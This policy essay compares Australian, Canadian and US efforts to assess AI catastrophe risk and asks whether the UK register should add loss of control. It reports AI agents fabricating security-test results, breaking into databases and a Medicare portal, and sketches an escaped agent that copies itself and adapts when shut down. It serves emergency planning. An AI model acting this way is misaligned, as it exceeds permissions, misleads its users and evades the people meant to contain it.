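British campaigners could get AI into the NSRA only by persuading a department to propose an entry. People in other countries have tried other approaches. An Australian charity asked experts to score AI risks, a Canadian think tank worked through AI scenarios with security officials, and the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophes. Each effort led to a published document that considers losing control of AI, which the British government's published assessments do not. But none made an official responsible for planning for it.

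### Sixty-four experts and the British method

Good Ancestors, a charity concerned with humanity's long-term future, published its *AI Legislation Stress Test* on 19 August 2025. Australia's Labor government was divided over AI regulation at the time. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, wanted a pause on compulsory "guardrails" until someone had identified which risks existing regulators could not handle. The charity offered its study as the answer to that question, but it was not neutral, since it also wanted an Australian AI Act.

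The charity used the UK's method because Australia had no national risk assessment of its own, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article summarising the study. The charity surveyed 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security or law. The press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), says they came from top universities, law firms and AI labs, but does not explain how the charity chose them.

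The experts considered five threats:

- **Unreliable agent actions.** An AI agent tries to do what its user wants but fails, for instance by inventing the results of a security test.
- **Unauthorised agent actions.** An agent competently does something its user did not want, such as breaking into a confidential database while researching a market.
- **Open-weight misuse.** Somebody removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.
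- **Access to dangerous capabilities.** A model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build biological, chemical or other weapons.
- **Loss of control.** A company loses control of a model that copies itself, improves itself or gets past containment.

For each threat, the experts judged how likely it was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm could be, and whether the government's measures were adequate. Moderate harm began at nine deaths or A$20 million (about £10 million) in economic losses. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. The NSRA uses the same bands for deaths.

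The charity reported the spread of answers in a submission to a government consultation on cyber security, Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025):

| Threat | Experts who thought moderate harm at least 55% likely | Experts who thought harm could reach 41 deaths or A$200 million | Experts who called current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
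| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, which they thought had a 40–50% chance of causing moderate harm and could kill between 201 and 1,000 Australians a year. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance, the lowest of the five, but 54% of them thought the result could be catastrophic. That would score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact on the British scales, so The Strategist compared it to a pandemic.

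### Why the scores do not fit the British matrix

That comparison is weaker than it looks. British assessors write one scenario and score both its likelihood and its impact. The Australian experts estimated the chance of any harm of A$20 million or more, then separately judged how bad the harm could be, so their two answers may be about different events.

Suppose there is a 15% chance that loss of control causes at least moderate harm. If half of those cases would be catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is 7.5%, which still scores 4 for likelihood. If one in ten would be, the chance is 1.5%, which scores 3. If one in a hundred would be, the chance is 0.15%, which scores 1.

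The definition of loss of control is also broad. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably got past containment, but the damage was far from catastrophic. Some of the study's harms are yearly totals. Thousands of small mistakes by AI agents could cost Australia A$20 million a year without causing an emergency, and British officials would call that a chronic risk.

The experts also disagreed a great deal, which a single point on a matrix would not show. On loss of control, nearly a fifth thought moderate harm was more likely than not, although the group's estimate was 10–20%. About a quarter thought the harm would stay below 41 deaths or A$200 million, while more than half chose the top band.

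The choice of experts probably matters more than their number. If the charity had drawn 64 people at random from a larger group of experts, the 54% figure for those expecting a catastrophe would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But a charity that campaigns on AI safety will tend to know people who worry about it, and some of the contributors it named worked in AI safety or governance.

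Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which found them much less preoccupied with existential danger than the headlines suggest. They may be wrong, because someone who can build an AI system may be bad at forecasting disasters. The British government has a similar problem when it chooses the experts who review the NSRA.

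Some outsiders have asked the public to assess the risks instead. The ANU National Security College's *Australian Attitudes to National Security, Risk and Resilience* (2026) includes a "national risk assessment by Australians", in which ordinary people judged the likelihood and consequences of threats. Their answers are good evidence of what Australians fear, but not of how likely those threats are.

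A larger expert study has not settled the matter. Researchers from Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, for 18 of the risks, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by about 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, and some respondents may have used 10% to mean "small but worth worrying about".

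The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above US$100 billion, which are very different disasters. Covid-19 cost Britain alone several times US$100 billion in 2020. The study is also not a fully independent check on the Australian one, because Greg Sadler, who led the Australian study, is listed in the paper.

The Australian study's judgement about existing safeguards is probably its most useful part, because it depends least on forecasting. Sadler argued that the medicines regulator can deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but that nobody was in charge of general-purpose AI. Anyone can check this by reading the law, however likely they think a disaster is.

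### What the Australian government did next

Ministers did not take the study's main advice at first. Their National AI Plan of December 2025 avoided the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that they had proposed, as Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* noted. The plan left each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own area and reserved new laws for gaps that emerged, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), although the charity had just told ministers that such a gap existed.

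The plan did promise steps to prepare for AI-related incidents, according to The Nightly's *Government plan raises fears AI will exacerbate national security challenges*. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the government was also about to launch an AI Safety Institute. The charity had asked for an institute and specialised incident response, so it may have had some influence. But Australia was already working with other countries' institutes and had an obvious reason to want its own.

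Ministers moved much further after an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. The public did not learn of it until September. The incident closely resembles the example of an unauthorised action in the charity's submission.

A bipartisan parliamentary committee wrote to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts stationed inside the leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models in return for permission to train them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support compulsory incident reporting.

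On 10 November the government announced mandatory standards for companies developing the most advanced AI. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, attributes the measures to the Medicare breach and says they include a dedicated regulator, rapid incident reports and independent evaluations of models. The standards are not yet law, and the government expects to legislate in early 2027.

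These measures are much closer to what the charity wanted than the December plan was. But they came 15 months after the charity's study and only two months after the public learned of the breach. They also regulate companies and don't create a national risk assessment, which Australia still lacks.

### A day with officials in Ottawa

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, worked with officials from the start. On 26 March 2025 it held a one-day workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies.

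The organisers did not ask anyone to estimate probabilities. They varied how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier, and used these to construct five versions of 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe them in a summary published in 2026:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
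| AI stall | About as capable as now, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice | More advanced but not yet at human level, and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
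| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | A threat to humanity's existence | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building one |

With this approach, officials don't have to score an event that has never happened. They can discuss what they would do about a rogue superintelligence without agreeing that one is coming.

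However, a minister cannot use the scenarios to decide which danger to spend money on first. The organisers picked them partly because governments had neglected the risks they illustrate, so their inclusion is not evidence that they are likely. They also describe the state of the whole world, whereas an emergency planner needs to know what fails, how quickly and who is affected. In three of the five, the suggested response is international cooperation, which an emergency planner cannot arrange.

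The summary's main conclusion is that governments must prepare for the full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. One recommendation raised at the workshop was to stop anyone from developing either until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. That is close to what ControlAI wants from the British government, and is surprising in the report of an event that a prime minister's department co-hosted.

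It is not Canadian policy, however. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say their summary is not meant to be authoritative and does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. These conditions let officials speak freely but make it almost impossible for outsiders to tell whether any official agreed with the recommendations or acted on them.

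### Congress orders an assessment

American legislators could instruct a department rather than having to persuade one. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. It became law on 23 December that year as part of the defence bill that Congress passes annually, so the Act, which covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and new technologies, did not need a separate final vote.

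U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* contains the main duties. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government, including the Pentagon and the FBI. Within a year, and every ten years after that, the secretary had to send Congress a report containing:

- expert estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years
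- separate estimates of the likelihood and consequences of the most worrying threats, where these were "reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall over the next ten years
- an explanation of what officials could not assess, and how to improve on it.

The Act covers risks decades ahead and sets no minimum likelihood, much as Hilton and CLTR had wanted the NSRA to do. It mentions "emerging technologies" but doesn't name AI.

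The Act also required the federal government to add an annex to each of its joint emergency plans, setting out a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. The planners had to assume that several kinds of infrastructure had failed, that state and local governments had largely stopped working, and that the armed forces could do little to help. FEMA would then test the strategy in an exercise. Because these plans start from the consequences of a disaster, they could be useful after one caused by AI even if nobody had predicted how it would happen.

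### How RAND treated AI

The department asked a research centre run by RAND to do the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed existing research on AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The department published it about ten months after the Act's deadline, going by the dates in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024).

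Willis and colleagues describe two kinds of danger from AI. AI could worsen other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, or it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure and possibly leave people with little power over their own future. They count slow harms as well as sudden ones, so they do not have to decide whether AI is an acute or a chronic risk.

They gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, which they called "deeply uncertain", because they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. For some natural hazards they could use the geological record. They put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at about 1 in 15,000 a year, which is well above the NSRA's threshold. An asteroid big enough to devastate the whole planet arrives about once every 10 million years, which is far below the threshold. Their assessment can't be used to determine whether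 AI falls above or below it.

Declining to give a number was honest, and the Act allowed it for individual threats, but the same uncertainty limited their advice. They listed ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as safer systems, human oversight, the ability to withdraw a faulty system and a pause in development. Under response and recovery, they marked AI "not applicable" because nobody knew how a catastrophe would unfold.

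RAND's study for the British government, published less than a year later, suggests that this was too pessimistic, since it recommended emergency measures for a loss of control. Officials can decide who will respond to an emergency without knowing how likely it is.

Willis and colleagues recommend that governments develop plans once assessments have adequate evidence. A cautious official could use this as a reason to wait indefinitely on AI. They also recommend adapting plans to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which seems better advice for AI because the technology may change faster than the evidence about it.

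### What became of the duty

The reporting duty was still in force in September 2026, according to U.S. Code's *§823 Report Required*. The next report is due by 23 December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but much too long for AI. The Act became law about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and on this timetable Congress would receive only two reports in the next 11 years.

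It is unclear whether the government has written the annexes or held the exercise. The Act sets no date for the annexes. The exercise is due within a year of the annexes, and a report on it within a year of the exercise, so neither deadline takes effect if officials never write the annexes. Although the law requires this work, its completion can still depend on whether anyone in Congress keeps asking about it.

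The three alternatives and the British campaign compare as follows:

| Route | Speed | Access to secret information | Official standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British campaign for an entry | No published entry for loss of control more than five years after *Future Proof* | Officials have it; the Lords committee of 2020–21 saw a restricted version of the NSRA | A lead department must plan for any risk that gets in |
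| Australian expert study | Needed no official permission | None | None |
| Canadian workshop | One day, with a public summary the following year | Security officials attended, but the summary contains only their general discussion | Co-hosted by the government, which is not bound by it |
| US Act | About 22 months from law to published assessment | The Act involved defence and security officials, but RAND reviewed only unclassified research | Required by law, but not necessarily the department's opinion |

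Classified information may matter less for assessing loss of control than for assessing terrorism. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to build a biological weapon, which would be very useful to an outsider estimating the risk of misuse. But much of the best evidence about loss of control is inside AI companies, and a security clearance does not give access to their unreleased models.

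The American case also shows how hard it is to combine independence with authority. Congress ordered the assessment, but the document carries a disclaimer that its findings do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. None of these three efforts created a body like the National Extreme Risks Institute that *Future Proof* proposed, which would have had both security-cleared staff and the freedom to publish its own judgement.

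## Would an entry in the register make a country better prepared for AI?

An entry on loss of control over AI is worth having only if somebody then prepares for that risk. Covid-19 is the best available test of whether listing a risk leads to preparation. Officials had put pandemics near the top of the register for more than a decade when the disease arrived, and the country was still badly prepared.

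### What an entry brings with it

A risk entered in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is assigned a scenario and a lead department, whose secretary of state is accountable for the plan. Officials also record what responders would need and what recovery would involve, according to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning.

The information then reaches people outside central government. Local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services, councils and the NHS, receive a restricted version of the NSRA and use it to write their own assessments and plans. A police force cannot use the science department's loss-of-control scenarios in this way if it has never seen them.

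The government also uses its worst-case scenarios to check how ready it is. The Cabinet Office compares 23 national response capabilities with the demands those scenarios would create, and in 2026 a dedicated team challenged the results for the first time. Similar local checks have covered cyberattacks, telecoms failures and excess deaths. If none of the scenarios includes an AI system that resists being shut down, these checks are unlikely to reveal that nobody knows how to stop one.

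In February 2026 an MP asked the science department how the government coordinated preparedness for loss of control. Narayan replied in March by describing research at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems safe, but did not name a committee, plan or exercise. Ministers often give vague answers, but a minister asked about flooding could easily have named all three.

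### The pandemic nobody had written down

Before Covid-19, officials planned for two kinds of outbreak. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the 2019 assessment estimated that a flu pandemic could kill 820,000 people and make half the population ill, while any other new disease would kill about 200. The published 2017 register had put deaths from such a disease at up to 100.

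Covid-19 fell between these scenarios. It killed a smaller share of the people it infected than Ebola did, but people without symptoms could spread it widely. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) found that the government had no specific plan for such a disease. The Cabinet Office told the auditors that scientists had considered such an outbreak less likely than the two the government had planned for.

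Baroness Hallett, who chaired the inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, *Module 1 report*, 2024). Officials had assumed that flu could represent every pandemic. They also planned mostly to cope with illness and death rather than to stop the disease spreading, so they gave too little thought to mass testing, contact tracing and isolation.

This supports the campaigners' case. An official who says that the entries for cyberattacks already cover a loss of control of AI makes a similar assumption, that one scenario can represent a whole group of emergencies. The assumption fails when one of them needs a different response. For Covid-19 the missing response was large-scale testing and tracing, and for AI it could be a way to contain a system that reacts to the people trying to stop it.

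But a new entry could create the same problem. If officials wrote a scenario in which an AI agent copies itself between data centres, planners might get good at disconnecting servers and still be unprepared for a model that stays where it is and quietly gives hospitals false results. An entry would need at least two scenarios to avoid this. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the use of multiple scenarios in the NSRA and intends to start applying the lessons in 2027.

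### The pandemic everybody had written down

Flu was a different kind of failure because officials had recognised the risk. The National Audit Office reported that the register had named a flu pandemic as the top non-malicious risk since 2008, and that all 38 local forums in England had listed it as a significant risk.

The government had even rehearsed for a flu pandemic in October 2016, when more than 950 people, including staff from 13 government departments, the NHS and six prisons, took part in Exercise Cygnus. The three-day simulation was set in the seventh week of a pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They drew 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals might need to move patients into a social care system that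 lacked the capacity to take them.

Ministers discussed pandemic flu four months later, but according to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned that main conclusion. They did set up a board to work on problems such as staff absences, excess deaths and emergency legislation, and its draft bill later became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Other lessons had less effect. For example, Cygnus had shown how hard it would be for large numbers of people to work from home, but most of the pandemic plans that the National Audit Office reviewed did not deal with this.

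In February and March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, a cross-government group judged that 82% of pandemic plans could not meet the demands of a real incident. The Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had no remit to formally check departments' plans, and had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Despite the top ranking, the government committed only about £3.8 million from 2009 to January 2020, or roughly £380,000 a year, to studies that scientists could start quickly in a pandemic.

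A smaller exercise is stronger evidence that rehearsing the right scenario is not enough. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, with only 50 confirmed cases. It produced 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and those two, which would have been the most useful four years later, were not finished.

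Listing flu did help, because responders used the resulting stockpile of protective equipment and ministers had a draft law to work from. But the country most lacked a large testing and tracing system, which neither of its scenarios had led officials to build. Covid-19 is therefore good evidence that a missing scenario can leave a serious gap, but not that listing the scenario will lead departments to fill it.

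South Korea expanded Covid testing quickly in 2020 because it had built laboratory networks after a real MERS outbreak, whereas Britain had only simulated one. If governments respond more to experience than to paperwork, the AI incidents of summer 2026 may improve preparedness more than an entry in the register would.

To fix the problem of follow-up, the government is setting up independent panels to examine its plans for the highest-impact emergencies, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. The panels are for whole-system risks, which the Cabinet Office takes from the NSRA, so officials would probably have to list loss of control over AI there before a panel examined it. This makes an entry more valuable than it would have been in 2016.

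In 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) recognised that listing a risk was not enough. It wanted the register to name the team responsible for each risk, set deadlines for reducing it and explain how the follow-up to exercises would be audited. These requests address what went wrong after Cygnus much better than a new entry would. The 2020 edition had short sections on what the government was doing about each risk, but CLTR noticed that the 2023 edition omitted most of this information.

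### Is AI more like a flood or a steam engine?

Stephen Cave's comparison of AI with the steam engine, which the House of Lords recorded in January 2021, is an argument against putting AI on the chart at all. He asked peers to imagine a similar committee considering the risks of steam 200 years earlier. If its members looked only at the machine, they might make rules to stop engines exploding or workers catching their hands in the gears, but they would miss the industrialisation of warfare, the rapid growth of cities, and the rise of communism and fascism.

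Cave argued that AI is just as general. At the time, the national assessment covered two digital risks, cyberattacks and disinformation, probably because they were fairly distinct. It also mixed up causes and outcomes. A flooded country is a bad outcome, while a cyberattack may or may not lead to one.

Cave suggested starting instead with a few bad outcomes, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and then asking what makes each more likely. Assessors looking at unrest could consider online disinformation together with millions of lorry drivers losing their jobs to automation. If the two were separate entries, assessors would probably miss how each makes the other worse.

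This argument is convincing against a single entry called "artificial intelligence", but less so against an entry for loss of control, which is closer to an exploding engine. Rules against engine explosions would have saved lives even though they would not have prevented fascism. The wider effects of AI on work and politics can stay in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, where the government already describes them.

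One narrow entry could make AI look fully assessed. A minister asked about AI and unemployment could point to the register and say that officials had assessed AI. Campaigners can make this less likely by asking for a precisely named scenario, as Iqbal Mohamed did in Parliament.

### Should planners start from the consequences?

Cave's approach resembles the planning for shared consequences that the Lords committee recommended. The 2026 register contains more about shared consequences than earlier editions did.

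The register's new entry for a digital outage lists what would stop working, including communications, emergency services, border control and broadcasting. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the government puts the outage's likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. The likelihood range covers three of the five bands. A hospital manager can still use the entry, because staff will need paper records and another way to call for help whatever caused the outage.

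This is a sensible way to prepare for AI, since nobody can predict exactly how an AI system would fail. A hospital that can run for three days without its network is safer from a hostile state, a solar storm and a rogue AI agent, so the money spent on preparing it is not wasted if the rogue agent never appears.

Before Covid-19, British planners had thought hard about the consequences of a pandemic, such as excess deaths and absent staff, but much less about stopping the disease itself. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry counted this among five major flaws in how Britain assessed risk. Planners who considered only the consequences of an AI emergency could neglect containment in the same way.

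General categories can also hide a lack of preparation, because they don't show which emergencies a government has planned for. In 2019 the Welsh government's corporate risk register used the term "disruption event" for every kind of civil emergency and did not specifically mention pandemic flu. Andrew Goodall, the government's most senior civil servant, later told the inquiry that the risks had been "too generalised" and had probably given "inappropriate assurance".

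### Is the list already too long?

The published register has grown from 38 risks in 2020 to 87, largely because officials began to publish many risks that, as CLTR noted, had previously appeared only in the classified assessment. Adding one more would make the register about 1% longer, which is too small an increase to justify leaving out a serious danger.

But every group with a neglected risk can say the same. Each new entry needs an owner, a scenario, expert reviewers and regular updates, and the staff who do this work also have to respond to real emergencies. A minister with 87 risks also needs to know which to deal with first. A risk's position on the matrix is a poor guide when its likelihood is very uncertain, as the Lords committee warned.

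Campaigners could accept loss of control as a second scenario under an existing cyber risk, rather than a separate entry, provided that it had its own containment plan. That would keep the register short and let officials reuse work on cyberattacks. But the department responsible for cyber security might treat the AI scenario as a minor variation, much as health officials treated other pandemics as versions of flu.

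### What would a department do the next day?

A specific scenario could help officials plan for "loss of control", a term they could reasonably call too vague to plan for. For example, an AI company might tell AISI on a Monday that one of its agents has escaped from a test, copied itself to rented servers in two countries and is breaking into other companies' accounts. By Tuesday the agent has disrupted a payment system, and engineers who shut down one copy find that another has changed its behaviour.

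That scenario is specific enough to plan for. It starts like the Hugging Face break-in earlier in 2026 but goes well beyond it. Officials would have to guess how many copies there were and how long containment would take, but they make similar guesses about "disease X". The science department's own loss-of-control scenarios may already cover some of this.

If the scenario entered the NSRA, the lead department could start on several jobs at once, though it could not finish most of them alone:

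| Job | What the department would need from others |
|---|---|
| Decide when an AI incident becomes a national emergency | Agreement from the Cabinet Office |
| Set up emergency contacts at AI companies and data centres | Cooperation from the companies |
| Find out which essential services depend on which models | Information from other departments and from operators |
| Establish who can order a company to shut down a system | New powers from Parliament, if existing law is not enough |
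| Rehearse the plan | Time from ministers, police and the companies |

Table-top exercises have shown senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France how difficult some of this is. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members during an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, which the research organisation RAND Europe developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute.

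In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had to decide whether to act against a company that their own government had promoted. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards, so pressuring the first company no longer solved the problem.

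Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed essential services were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not tell which to protect first. A department could work on all three problems before an emergency.

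These exercises involved at most 60 people and tested discussion more than practical skills. They were also about criminals misusing AI, so they offer only partial evidence about loss of control. Police can look for a criminal, who may also stop if the money runs out. But governments would need thresholds, contacts and independent technical advice in either case.

An earlier American exercise had a similar limitation. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for four hours to practise sharing information and coordinating their response to a cyberattack involving an AI system (SecurityWeek). Attacks on AI systems are worth rehearsing, but the attacker is still a person.

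The value of an exercise also depends on who takes part. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* told the Lords committee about a Swedish national exercise that included 15 agencies, parliament, companies and the central bank (*Corrected oral evidence*, House of Lords). The Swedes concluded that the top leaders of each organisation had to attend, because they would set priorities in a crisis. In an AI emergency, those leaders would include executives at the companies whose models might be involved.

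CLTR made a similar point in a September 2025 report on AI emergencies. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, CLTR wanted the government to test the country's readiness regularly with leading AI companies and to have strong legal powers to direct them during an incident. An entry in the register cannot create such powers, but a department that tried to write a plan would soon find out whether it had them.

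An article in The Strategist makes this argument for Australia, where the law on protecting critical infrastructure does not treat the computers that run advanced AI as a distinct source of risk. The article recommends writing an AI crisis plan and rehearsing it through the national exercise programme. Australia has no national risk assessment, so it would have to do this without an entry.

Britain could do the same. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office highlighted two national exercises: Exercise Pegasus, the country's largest ever pandemic exercise, and one on home defence planned for 2027. In September the government announced an incident response team for AI agents, and AISI has already helped write an AI crisis scenario for three other governments to practise on. Officials could replace the criminals in that scenario with an AI system acting on its own, and run it in London before they next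 revise the register.
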